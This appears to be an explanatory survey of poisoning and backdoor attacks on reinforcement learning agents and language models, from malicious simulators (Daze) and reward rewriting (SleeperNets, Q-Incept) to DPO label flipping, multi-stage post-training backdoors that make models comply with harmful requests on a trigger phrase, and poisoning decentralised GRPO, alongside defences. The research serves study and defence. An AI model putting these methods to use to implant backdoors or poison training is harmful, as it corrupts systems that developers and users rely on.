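The agent has learned about the wrong world, so a defender can try to correct the agent before deployment. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023), many agents train in worlds that have the same kind of physics but different settings. A central server uses their experience to train a model that can adapt quickly to any world of this kind.

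Before deployment, a poisoned agent downloads the model and takes a few steps in the real environment. It uses those steps to infer the environment's true settings, then trains in the corrected model to repair its policy. In the hilly grid, poisoned agents performed well again after two episodes in the real environment. The method also worked for balancing a pole on a cart.

This method exploits the fact that attacks on physical settings change their values but not the form of the physics, so an agent that knows the form has little left to learn. The method would be less useful if the attacker changed the world in a way the shared model could not represent. It also requires a safe chance to test the real environment and assumes that the server and the link to it are secure.

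### One poisoned participant among many

The method just described is a form of federated learning, in which several agents train separately and share what they have learned without sharing their raw data. Usually, each agent sends its updated policy to a server, which averages the policies and sends the result back. The server has no access to the agents' raw data, so it cannot check it.

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker who controls a few of the participants. For example, someone might buy a device that belongs to the network and feed false signals to its sensors. The device then trains on bad data, and the damage spreads to the other participants when their models are averaged.

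This attacker falsifies a participant's observations, and the experiments used false rewards. Neither changes the environment, despite the title, but Wu and colleagues list the attack under environment manipulation. An attacker who did alter a participant's surroundings could influence the average in the same way, and even that participant would have no false records to find.

Many of the victims were actor-critic learners, which train a policy (the actor) and a network that estimates the value of each state (the critic). The attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards and uses it to decide which false rewards will do the most damage. It also trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends that one to the server.

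Ma and colleagues prove that a small enough change to one participant's rewards lowers the whole system's performance, under conditions that include a single training step per round. The more participants there are, the smaller the change must be for the proof to hold. In experiments, one attacker clearly reduced the performance of PPO systems in several simulated control tasks, while random changes to its rewards had little effect.

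Those systems had only three or four participants, so the attacker controlled a third or a quarter of the average. For the simpler policy-gradient learners, the paper reports only the largest system that the attacker managed to poison, which again had three or four participants. It is therefore unclear what a single malicious device could do in a network of thousands.

### Another agent in the same world

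An attacker may be able to poison training just by acting as a competitor, without tampering with anything. Suppose a rival van parks at R during training and takes half the customers. Serving there now earns the first van 1, so travelling there from L is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the van learns to stay at L. The attack is limited by what the rival's own actions can do. If the rival could take no more than 40 per cent of the trade, travelling would still be worth 10.8 and the attack would fail.

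*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of attack. The attacker controls one agent, called the peer, while the victim learns to respond to it. The attacker tries to depart as little as possible from the peer's default policy.

Their simplest example is a one-step game. The peer chooses A or B, and the victim chooses A, B or neither. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed amount r, between 0 and 1, for choosing neither. By default the peer always chooses A, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to choose neither.

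The peer's best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, which makes A and B worth 0.5 each to the victim. The attack therefore works only if r exceeds 0.5 by the required margin. An attacker who could change rewards directly would just raise r above 1.

In larger environments, even telling whether an attack exists can be difficult. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. The peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the two effects multiply. If the peer cannot influence transitions and the victim keeps visiting every state, the problem can be solved efficiently.

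NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular system is hard to attack. The attacker can search by holding the visiting frequencies fixed, improving the peer's policy slightly, recalculating the frequencies and repeating. This search found successful attacks in a navigation task and in a warehouse task where the victim ordered stock and the peer controlled demand. These attacks required less effort from the attacker than those found by simpler methods. Attacking was harder when the victim was a less exact optimiser or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, and in some settings the search found no solution.

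### Who can change a training world?

One objection is that few attackers can alter the physics of the world where an agent trains. Someone who could reshape terrain or control the wind would probably have easier ways to cause harm.

The usual reply is that much training takes place in simulators, where wind and friction are settings in a program, and that developers often rely on simulators supplied by others. Xu and colleagues say that third parties can easily gain access to such settings, but they support this with simulated experiments and cite no real incident. The Daze backdoor attack also assumes a malicious simulator. A simulator also helps the defender, because a developer with a trusted copy can compare the two versions, which is harder to do with a physical environment such as a road.

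The objection is weaker when the attacker legitimately controls part of the training environment. Customers determine the demand that a stock-ordering agent faces, and competitors set their own prices. In a military example from Lu and colleagues, one side sends drones to learn whether the other has a strong air defence before launching a large attack, and the defender decides what the drones encounter.

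As in the same authors' attack on state labels, the defender chooses at random. If it has the air defence, it switches it on for the whole training period with probability one half. If it doesn't, it borrows one with the same probability. Either way, the drones have an even chance of meeting a working defence, so an opponent who began by thinking the defender was equally likely to have one or not learns nothing from the drones' reports, even though they are accurate.

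## How do backdoor attacks combine these points of attack?

Most backdoor attacks fall into more than one category because the attacker has to change at least two things during training. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the states the agent observes. The attacker also alters rewards, actions or transitions so that the agent learns that the attacker's chosen action leads to high reward whenever the trigger is present.

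Suppose an attacker wants the van to idle whenever a certain lamp is lit. The attacker has to make the van learn a higher value for idling than for serving when the lamp is lit, while still learning a higher value for serving when it is off. Showing the van the lamp during training is not enough, because serving at R under the lamp still earns a reward of 2. The van therefore learns the same values as it would with the lamp off, 20 for serving and 18 for idling.

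### The two aims

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) write the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the policy the agent learns from poisoned training, and π the policy it would have learned from clean training.

- **Success:** make π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger, as high as possible on average over all states.
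- **Stealth:** make the average gap |V(s) under π⁺ − V(s) under π| as small as possible, with both values measured in the clean environment.

This definition of stealth covers only the finished agent's performance, so an attack can meet it and still leave training data that look very strange.

Cui, Han and colleagues add a third aim in *BadRL*, which is to make the triggered agent lose as much reward as possible. A high success rate doesn't guarantee this, because a wrong action doesn't always reduce the agent's reward. They give the example of the opening state of the Atari game Breakout, where a mistake may have no effect on the result.

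### Fixed rewards

TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues published in 2019, was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. While an agent learns to play Atari games, the attacker adds the trigger to some states. On those steps the attacker also replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. In a stronger version, the attacker sometimes overrides the agent's action too, so that the agent tries the target action more often.

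In the two-place world, these rewards make idling at R under the lamp appear to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and serving −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, assuming the lamp is lit too rarely to affect the value of later states. At L the attack barely works, because idling appears to be worth 17.2 and travelling 17. If serving at R paid 3 instead of 2, travelling from L under the lamp would appear to be worth 26 and idling 25.3, so the van would travel even when the lamp was lit.

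A larger fixed reward would solve that problem but could stop the agent from performing normally. If the agent collects a bonus in every triggered state, it may take a longer route to its goal to pass through more of them. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some environments fixed rewards fail at one of the two aims, no matter how large the rewards are or how often the attacker adds the trigger.

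BadRL keeps the fixed rewards but uses them on very few steps. The attacker estimates the clean Q-values in a simulator, then calculates an "attack value" for each state, which is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the target action. If the target action is idling, the attack value is 1.8 at L and 2 at R, so the attacker prefers to poison R. BadRL also fits a separate trigger to each state, chosen so that the network learns it easily. Cui and colleagues report success rates of almost 100 per cent after poisoning 0.003 per cent of training steps, compared with 0.025 per cent for TrojDRL.

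BadRL did much worse when Rathbun and colleagues tested it with a handmade trigger and no control over actions. It succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on Breakout, 47.2 per cent on another Atari game, Q*bert, and 0.2 per cent on a simulated motorway merge. The test compares how the attacks use rewards, but it isn't a fair test of BadRL as a whole because this version lacked the fitted triggers.

### Inner-loop and outer-loop access

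In inner-loop attacks such as TrojDRL and BadRL, the attacker intervenes while the agent interacts with its environment. The attacker must decide whether to poison each step as soon as it sees the state, without knowing what will follow. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the episode ends, then edits the recorded trajectory before the agent learns from it.

SleeperNets uses this hindsight to set each reward according to what happened next. On a triggered step, the new reward is

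(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ · V(next state)

When the learner later calculates the action's value, it adds γ · V(next state) back, so the two terms cancel. The target action therefore always has a value of 1 and every other action a value of 0, whatever the consequences. For a van at R under the lamp, the attacker would record a reward of 1 − 18 = −17 for idling and 0 − 18 = −18 for serving.

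That change alone would ruin the agent's normal behaviour, because a lit R would be worth 1 instead of 20 and the van would avoid going there. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, here by adding 0.9 × (20 − 1) = 17.1. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with both changes, a policy that is optimal in the poisoned environment always takes the target action under the trigger and is also optimal in the clean environment. A real attacker doesn't know the values in these formulas and estimates them from the rewards later in the same episode, which is why the attack needs outer-loop access.

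SleeperNets succeeded 100 per cent of the time on six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. TrojDRL, without control over actions, had success rates from 57.2 to 99.8 per cent. Agents poisoned by SleeperNets kept at least 96.5 per cent of their normal return on average. Because SleeperNets reached full success early, the attacker could poison less as training went on, and on Breakout the final share of poisoned steps was 0.001 per cent.

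### Staying within the normal range of rewards

A reward of −17 would be easy to notice when rewards run from 0 to 2. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) found the same problem in practice in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards in their version of Q*bert lie between 0 and 1, but the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced values from about −5 to +6. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which can undo such an attack even if nobody suspects one.

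An attacker who keeps rewards within the normal range can make up for only a limited loss of future reward. For example, suppose that the largest normal reward is 1, and that one action leads to this reward at every later step while the target action ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 9, but the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1. Forcing the agent to try the target action more often, as the stronger version of TrojDRL does, doesn't help because it doesn't change that action's value.

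In adversarial inception, the attacker also changes the recorded action. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded state and relabels the action as the target action. If the van served at R, the record now shows it idling under the lamp, earning 2 and staying at R, so idling there appears to be worth 20. When the attacker adds the lamp without relabelling the action, it cuts the reward to the minimum, so serving under the lamp appears to be worth 18. In the example with the early ending, the target action would now be worth 1 + 9 = 10.

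Q-Incept is the practical version of this attack. The attacker trains its own Q-network on the agent's experience to judge which steps went well. The table shows success rates when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the range seen so far.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
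| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging on a motorway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Most of Q-Incept's advantage comes from the relabelling. Without it, the attack's success on the network-defence task stayed below 5 per cent. Breakout is easy to poison because standing still for a few steps rarely matters. The motorway task was the hardest to poison. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is because its rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty, and because a crash ends the episode immediately.

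### Daze: a backdoor that leaves rewards alone

All the attackers described so far have to change rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can neither change nor see them, but who writes a simulator and releases it for others to use. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward, so the attacker doesn't know what task the agent is learning.

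This is an inner-loop attack because the simulator has to respond at every step. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues argued that outer-loop attacks require no more access than inner-loop ones. But the Daze paper notes that outer-loop attacks often need malware that can read and write the memory of the victim's machine.

On a small share of steps, the malicious simulator adds the trigger to the state it reports. If the agent responds with the target action, the trigger disappears and training continues as if the agent had acted normally. If the agent does anything else, it becomes "dazed", meaning that for several steps the simulator carries out random actions instead of the ones the agent chooses. The simulator also marks the states it reports during this time, for example with visual noise, so the agent can tell them apart from normal states.

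The user's code calculates correct rewards throughout. Rewards are low during a daze because random actions usually achieve little, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to less reward. For a van at R under the lamp, idling has its usual value of 20. Serving leads to random actions, and if the van takes eight of them before it resumes the best policy, the value is only about 11.3.

The table compares how the van would value its two main options at R under the lamp.

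| Attack | Access | Altered besides the lamp | Idle | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | any | nothing | 18 | 20 |
| TrojDRL | inner loop | rewards | 19 | 17 |
| SleeperNets | outer loop | rewards | 1 | 0 |
| Q-Incept | outer loop | recorded actions, rewards | 20 | 18 |
| Daze | inner loop, in the simulator | executed actions | 20 | 11.3 |

### What the theory guarantees

Daze depends on one assumption about the victim's task, that an optimal policy does better than a random choice of action in every state. The two-place world satisfies this assumption. At R, a single random action is worth (20 + 16.2 + 18)/3, or about 18.1, compared with 20 for serving. At L, it is worth 17.1, compared with 18 for travelling.

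Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal in the original environment when the trigger is absent.

The proof compares the poisoned simulator with a harmless version that has the same marks but leaves the agent in control during a daze. An agent in the harmless version can copy anything that happens in the poisoned one by choosing random actions whenever it sees the daze mark, so the best value in the poisoned simulator cannot exceed the best value in the harmless version. An agent that always obeys the trigger reaches that value, since it is never dazed. An agent that sometimes ignores the trigger does only as well as one that chooses to act at random, and by assumption acting at random is not optimal. The second theorem follows because an agent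 that always obeys the trigger faces the original task at all steps without the trigger.

The assumption can fail in individual states. For example, if two routes to a destination are equally long, choosing between them at random does not lower the agent's return. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such states, because a dazed agent will probably reach a state where random actions do lower its return.

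The theorems describe optimal policies, and a neural network may not learn one. The practical attack also differs from the theory in what happens after the agent obeys the trigger. In the theory, the environment moves on as if the agent had taken the action it would have chosen without the trigger. A real simulator can't look up that choice, so it shows the same state again without the trigger and lets the agent choose, which uses up a step. If the user's code gives no reward for that step, idling under the lamp at R is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than the 18.1 for serving and incurring one random action. With two random actions, obeying the lamp becomes the better choice at both places.

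The practical simulator also departs from the theory by fixing the length of each daze in advance instead of ending it at random. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer the daze lasts, and a setting k controls the scale. In experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the trigger on 1 per cent of steps, the attack's success rate rose from 40 per cent at k = 1 to 92 per cent at k = 8 and 96 per cent at k = 16. With the trigger on 2 per cent of steps and k = 16, the agent's normal return fell by about a third.

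### Results in simulation and on robots

The main experiments used PPO agents and k = 8. The first three tasks in the table use MuJoCo robots with continuous actions, and an attack on them succeeds if every component of the action is within 0.2 of the target. The other four tasks are Atari games.

| Task | Success | Normal return after Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
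| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The simulator showed the trigger on 1 per cent of steps in MuJoCo and 0.3 per cent in Atari, and dazed the agent on a further 0.1 to 2 per cent. SleeperNets, which had full control over rewards, succeeded every time on the four Atari games. Its success rate never exceeded 7.5 per cent on the MuJoCo tasks. However, the original attack was designed for discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues adapted it themselves, so a better adaptation might do more. The MuJoCo trigger was also artificial, an extra number added to the state.

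Daze worked against other learning algorithms too. With TD3, which learns the value of dazed states directly, the attack's success rate on the MuJoCo tasks rose to at least 99.5 per cent. With DQN on Breakout, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time at the usual trigger rate and 90 per cent of the time with a trigger rate of 1 per cent.

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned agents from simulation to real robots with depth cameras. The first robot had to wait for another robot to clear a crossing, and the second had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in front of the camera. In the recorded runs, both robots did their tasks properly without the foam. When it was there, the first drove into the other robot at the crossing, and the second turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

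The success rates of 92 and 93 per cent for these two tasks come from simulation. The evidence from the physical robots comes from demonstration runs, which show that the backdoor can still work on hardware but not how often it would.

### How to classify Daze

Daze enters through the environment, since the attacker supplies the simulator. It also adds marks to the states the agent sees and replaces the actions the agent chose. Rathbun and colleagues stress that the simulated physics stay the same and that the attack only cuts the link between chosen and executed actions. But the agent can't distinguish a simulator that replaces "serve" with a random action from a world where serving has random results. The paper's own mathematics represents the attack as a changed transition function.

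Separating the attacker's access from what the attacker alters makes the classification clearer. Daze uses access to the environment to alter states and actions. An attacker with access to the agent's communication channels could make the same changes without supplying a simulator.

Daze can also teach behaviour that Liu and Lai's action attacks cannot, because those attacks need some action that is worse than the target. Daze can make even the worst action attractive, because an agent that takes it gets the results of its own preferred action. But the simulator must also tamper with the target action every time it shows the trigger.

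### Poisoned datasets

Against an offline learner, the attacker has to put both the trigger and the incentive into the recorded data. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes the state, action and reward in 5 per cent of a dataset. It picks the records where a Q-network's prediction is furthest from the observed result, because these influence learning most.

Modern offline algorithms avoid anything unlike their training data, so the attacker makes a trigger from values that are normal individually but unusual together. The attacker sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile and leaves the readings that usually rise and fall with it unchanged. The attacker then replaces the recorded action with a slightly worse version, close enough to the data that the algorithm can still learn it, and gives it a high reward.

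The results depend heavily on how often the trigger appears after training. A simulated walking robot trained with CQL, a cautious offline algorithm, scored 3,430 without the trigger, 3,166 when it appeared every 20 steps and 452 when it appeared every 10 steps. Under an earlier attack called BAFFLE, which poisons 10 per cent of the data, the robot scored 1,336 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps.

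Altering more records did not always help the attacker. On Hopper, doubling the share of altered records to 10 per cent cut the agent's normal score from 1,941 to 937. Developers would probably never deploy an agent that performs so badly without the trigger.

### Triggers in the physical world

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, a month before the Daze paper, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a real robot and measured how often they worked. The robot navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see, but can't control the laser readings, which change with the robot's position. An agent that learned to react to the patch alongside one set of readings may not react when the readings differ.

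Huang and colleagues therefore trained the agent on a wide range of patches from an image generator, and varied their size and brightness. Their backdoor worked in 83.5 per cent of trials, compared with 57 per cent for BadRL, 34.5 per cent for TrojDRL and 21.3 per cent for SleeperNets. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean agent. When they used a single fixed patch instead, the backdoor's success rate fell to 43.4 per cent.

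The comparison is less even than it looks because the paper's attack requires control over the learning algorithm. The paper describes an attacker who can only add patches to a small part of the training data, but its training procedure also adjusts the policy directly towards the target action whenever a patch is present. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to make the target action appear rewarding.

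### Backdoors from components and finished models

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that research has focused too much on attackers who break into a training run. Developers seldom inspect the code libraries and trained models they take from public repositories, so an attacker could tamper with those instead.

The first attack, TrojanentRL, hides malicious code in the rollout buffer, the code that stores recent experience for the learner. The altered buffer changes observations and rewards before they reach the network. This resembles the earlier attacks in what it alters, but the attacker never has to enter the victim's system, and every agent that trains with the buffer acquires the backdoor.

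Their second attack, InfrectroRL, takes place after training and needs no training data. The attacker edits the network's weights so that one neuron in each layer acts as part of a switch, which the trigger turns on. This creates a backdoor without poisoning the training, so an audit of the training data would find nothing. Vyas and colleagues report that both attacks rivalled earlier ones on six Atari games.

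### Detection and mitigation

The simplest defence is to check whether rewards fall within their normal range. In the examples that Rathbun and colleagues analyse, this check detects TrojDRL and SleeperNets without false alarms. Clipping rewards also weakens both attacks on many tasks, though not on Breakout. Neither measure stops Q-Incept, which keeps rewards within the normal range, or Daze, which doesn't change rewards at all.

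Q-Incept has a different weakness, because its relabelled actions never took place. A developer could catch the relabelling by comparing the records with a separate log of the agent's actions, unless the attacker could edit that log too.

Other defences try to remove the trigger from the agent's observations after training. State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a set of clean states to learn what normal observations look like, then filters out whatever doesn't fit. Against Q-Incept on Q*bert, it cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent, and the agent still played well.

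However, the filter doesn't remove the trigger completely, so an attacker who runs the same filter in advance can train the agent to respond to what is left. When Rathbun and colleagues did this, every filter setting either let the attack through or ruined the agent's play. They conclude that BIRD, another defence that aims to work against any backdoor, has similar shortcomings, but the experiment they describe covers only sanitisation and assumes the attacker can reproduce the defender's filter.

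The developer can also retrain the agent, since further training on clean data may overwrite a backdoor. This won't remove TrojanentRL if the developer reuses the corrupted buffer, which would plant the backdoor again. Replacing the buffer first would avoid this, but the developer would have to suspect the buffer. Vyas and colleagues report that InfrectroRL also evaded two leading defences.

In February 2026, Rathbun and colleagues knew of no defence that applied directly to Daze. Sanitisation needs clean observations. A developer whose only simulator is malicious cannot collect these in simulation but could record some on a real robot, if they have one, though probably far fewer than a clean simulator would provide.

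Watching for odd behaviour in the simulator may not help much either. Developers often add noise to observations and actions, a practice called domain randomisation, so that an agent trained in simulation can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues warn that triggers and random actions could be mistaken for this noise, especially when thousands of simulations run at once. They recommend that developers use simulators they built themselves or whose source code they can inspect, but acknowledge that an inspection could miss the attack.

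## Where can poison enter when the learner is a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then put it through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, to make its answers more useful. The reinforcement learning follows the same loop as the food van's, but some of the parts match only roughly.

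In the usual set-up for a chatbot, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is a single score for that response. The episode then ends, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model wrote. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this one-step problem with training agents that use tools, where each action can change what the model sees next. In *ProgAgent* (2026), for example, the environment consists of databases, files and executable tools, and a program checks the result at the end.

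| Part of the loop | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the task so far, plus files and databases the agent may not see in full |
| Action | the whole response | text or a tool call |
| Reward | a score from a preference model or an automatic checker | usually an automatic check, such as whether tests pass |
| Environment | only the supply of prompts | tools, files and the sandbox they run in |

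How the parts of a reinforcement learning system map onto a language model depends partly on the choice of unit. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, with a reward only at the end. Someone who changes one word of a response has replaced an action on that view, but has altered only part of one on Lambert's.

State poisoning is also harder to define for a chatbot. A van at R that observes L has a true location that differs from its observation, but a prompt has no true state behind it. If an attacker adds a prompt to the dataset, the model does answer that prompt, so the attack resembles environment poisoning. When the model uses tools, state poisoning is again distinct from environment poisoning, because a tool can report that a file is empty when it isn't.

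### From comparisons to a policy

The loosest fit is the reward. People find it hard to score a response consistently, so labellers usually compare two responses and pick the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into rewards by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose 100 people compare two written plans for the van, "serve at L" and "travel to R", and 80 prefer travelling. The reward gap that best fits these labels is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If an attacker flips 31 of the 80 labels, travelling has 49 votes and serving has 51, so serving gets the higher reward. An attacker who could falsify numerical rewards might reverse the ranking with a large change to one record, but each flipped label moves only one vote.

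In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on such comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the labels directly. In the simplest case, the starting policy picks each plan half the time and β, the DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point, is 1. A policy trained on the clean labels then travels 80 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for one trained on the poisoned labels.

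*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published in May 2026, analyses label-flipping attacks on DPO. The attacker can flip labels in an existing dataset but cannot add comparisons or edit responses, and tries to make the learner adopt a target policy with as few flips as possible. The theory covers log-linear policies, which represent each response as a fixed list of features and learn one weight per feature.

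For these policies, flipping a given label has the same effect whatever the current policy is on the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights. Suppose the policy implies a 70 per cent chance that a labeller would prefer response A. A label for A pulls the policy towards A with a strength of only 0.3, because the policy already favours A. A flipped label pulls it towards B with a strength of 0.7, a total change of 1. If the policy implies a 90 per cent chance, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the total change is still 1.

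The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins. Let g† be the gradient of the clean training objective at the target policy, which measures how strongly clean training would push the learner away from it. The attack succeeds if the shifts from the chosen flips add up to −g†. Deciding whether such a set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, but a simple bound shows how many flips the attacker needs at least:

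number of flips ≥ (‖g†‖ − tolerated error) / 2β

The attacker needs more flips if their effects point in different directions. Suppose the attacker can flip ten labels, and each flip shifts the gradient by a vector of length at most 1. Ten shifts in the same direction could cancel a gradient of length 10. If the cosine of the angle between any two shifts is at most 0.2, the limit falls to √(10 + 0.2 × 90), or about 5.3. The attacker then can't reach any target policy with a longer gradient, whatever search method they use.

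In one experiment, researchers tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Both methods found the same seven comparisons to flip, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in about 0.0001 seconds. The poisoned policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. But the researchers had picked the seven flips first and built the target from them. The test therefore shows that the methods can recover an attack known to exist, which is easier than finding one for a goal the attacker chose freely. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

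### Defending the labels

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), use this property for defence. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its effect but doesn't change the size, so a defender can calculate how much harm each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. They propose removing the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

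The defence was tested on 160,000 comparisons, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped as a severe stress test. When the attacker flipped the labels with the largest effects, removing those comparisons cut the learned policy's divergence from the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against the faster targeted attack from the May paper. Regularisation alone, which keeps the policy near its starting point, left a divergence of 0.130, and adding the removal rule reduced it only to 0.118. A targeted attacker chooses flips for their direction as well as their size, so the rule misses many of them. The defence can also do more harm than good when there are few flips, because it discards clean data.

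False labels may change a model's preferences much more than its behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the comparisons favoured responses that were negative about AI whenever a related topic came up. After DPO, two models ranked the poisoned response above the alternative in about 99 per cent of cases, up from less than 7 per cent. Yet they expressed the negative view in only 30 and 7 per cent of their own responses. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, but the model may still be more likely to write something else.

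### Poison at successive stages

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages, with data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) study attacks on more than one of these stages. They used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training with either DPO or PPO with a reward model.

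The attacker wanted a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attacker replaced some of the 4,500 example refusals in the fine-tuning data with harmful answers, and also added the phrase to some prompts in the preference data and flipped their labels.

Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough to make the fine-tuned models comply with more than 90 per cent of triggered requests. Preference training on clean data then reduced the compliance rate to almost zero. The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO.

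| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Backdoor success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing the security of each stage separately creates a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attacker looks harmless alone. The DPO results only partly support this, because a single attacker who poisoned 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time. The paper treats 0.5 per cent of one dataset plus 1 per cent of another as a total budget of 1.5 per cent, although the datasets differ in size.

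The PPO results are stronger evidence. Poisoning 5 per cent of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both produced a working backdoor in every model except the smallest. Clean preference training had suppressed the earlier backdoor without removing it. But when a clean DPO stage came between fine-tuning and PPO, the poisoned reward model could not revive the backdoor.

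### Training with automatic checkers

Many developers now train models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, saying it is essentially robust to preference poisoning because its training uses no outside preference labels.

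That is correct, but it blocks only one route for poisoning. The prompts and reference answers still come from a dataset, and an agent's tools supply information that an attacker might control. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor through the training prompts without altering the checker.

A model whose rewards are checked automatically in one training stage may still learn from preference labels in others. In Lambert's account, the open Tülu 3 recipe trains on about a million preference pairs before the stage with automatically checked rewards. DeepSeek R1's final stage combines automatically checked rewards with preference models. An attacker who can't use false labels in one stage may therefore be able to use them in another.

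### Shared answers in decentralised training

GRPO suits decentralised training, in which participants generate answers and share them, and each updates its own model on the whole pool. Participants exchange only text, which is far less data than model weights. But each participant then learns from answers that others may have tampered with.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows why poisoning can succeed even when the checker grades answers correctly. GRPO scores an answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of twelve answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies that score to every token in the answer, so if a correct answer also contains an irrelevant sentence, the model learns the sentence along with the solution.

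In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the others trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. The malicious participant tried to spread four kinds of behaviour:

- **An irrelevant phrase:** after about 40 rounds, almost all of the honest models' answers contained it.
- **A false sum:** about 90 per cent of relevant answers treated two and two as making five.
- **An outside code library:** just over half of the programs imported it.
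- **Needless length:** answers became more than twice as long.

The effect of reducing the malicious share depended on how the participants divided the work. When everyone answered the same questions, honest answers competed with the poisoned ones, and the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. Reducing the share made little difference when each participant chose its own questions, because the attacker supplied every answer to the questions it chose.

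This attack is similar to action poisoning, except that the learner assigns the reward to the answer that earned it. But someone else wrote that answer, and the learner comes to imitate it.

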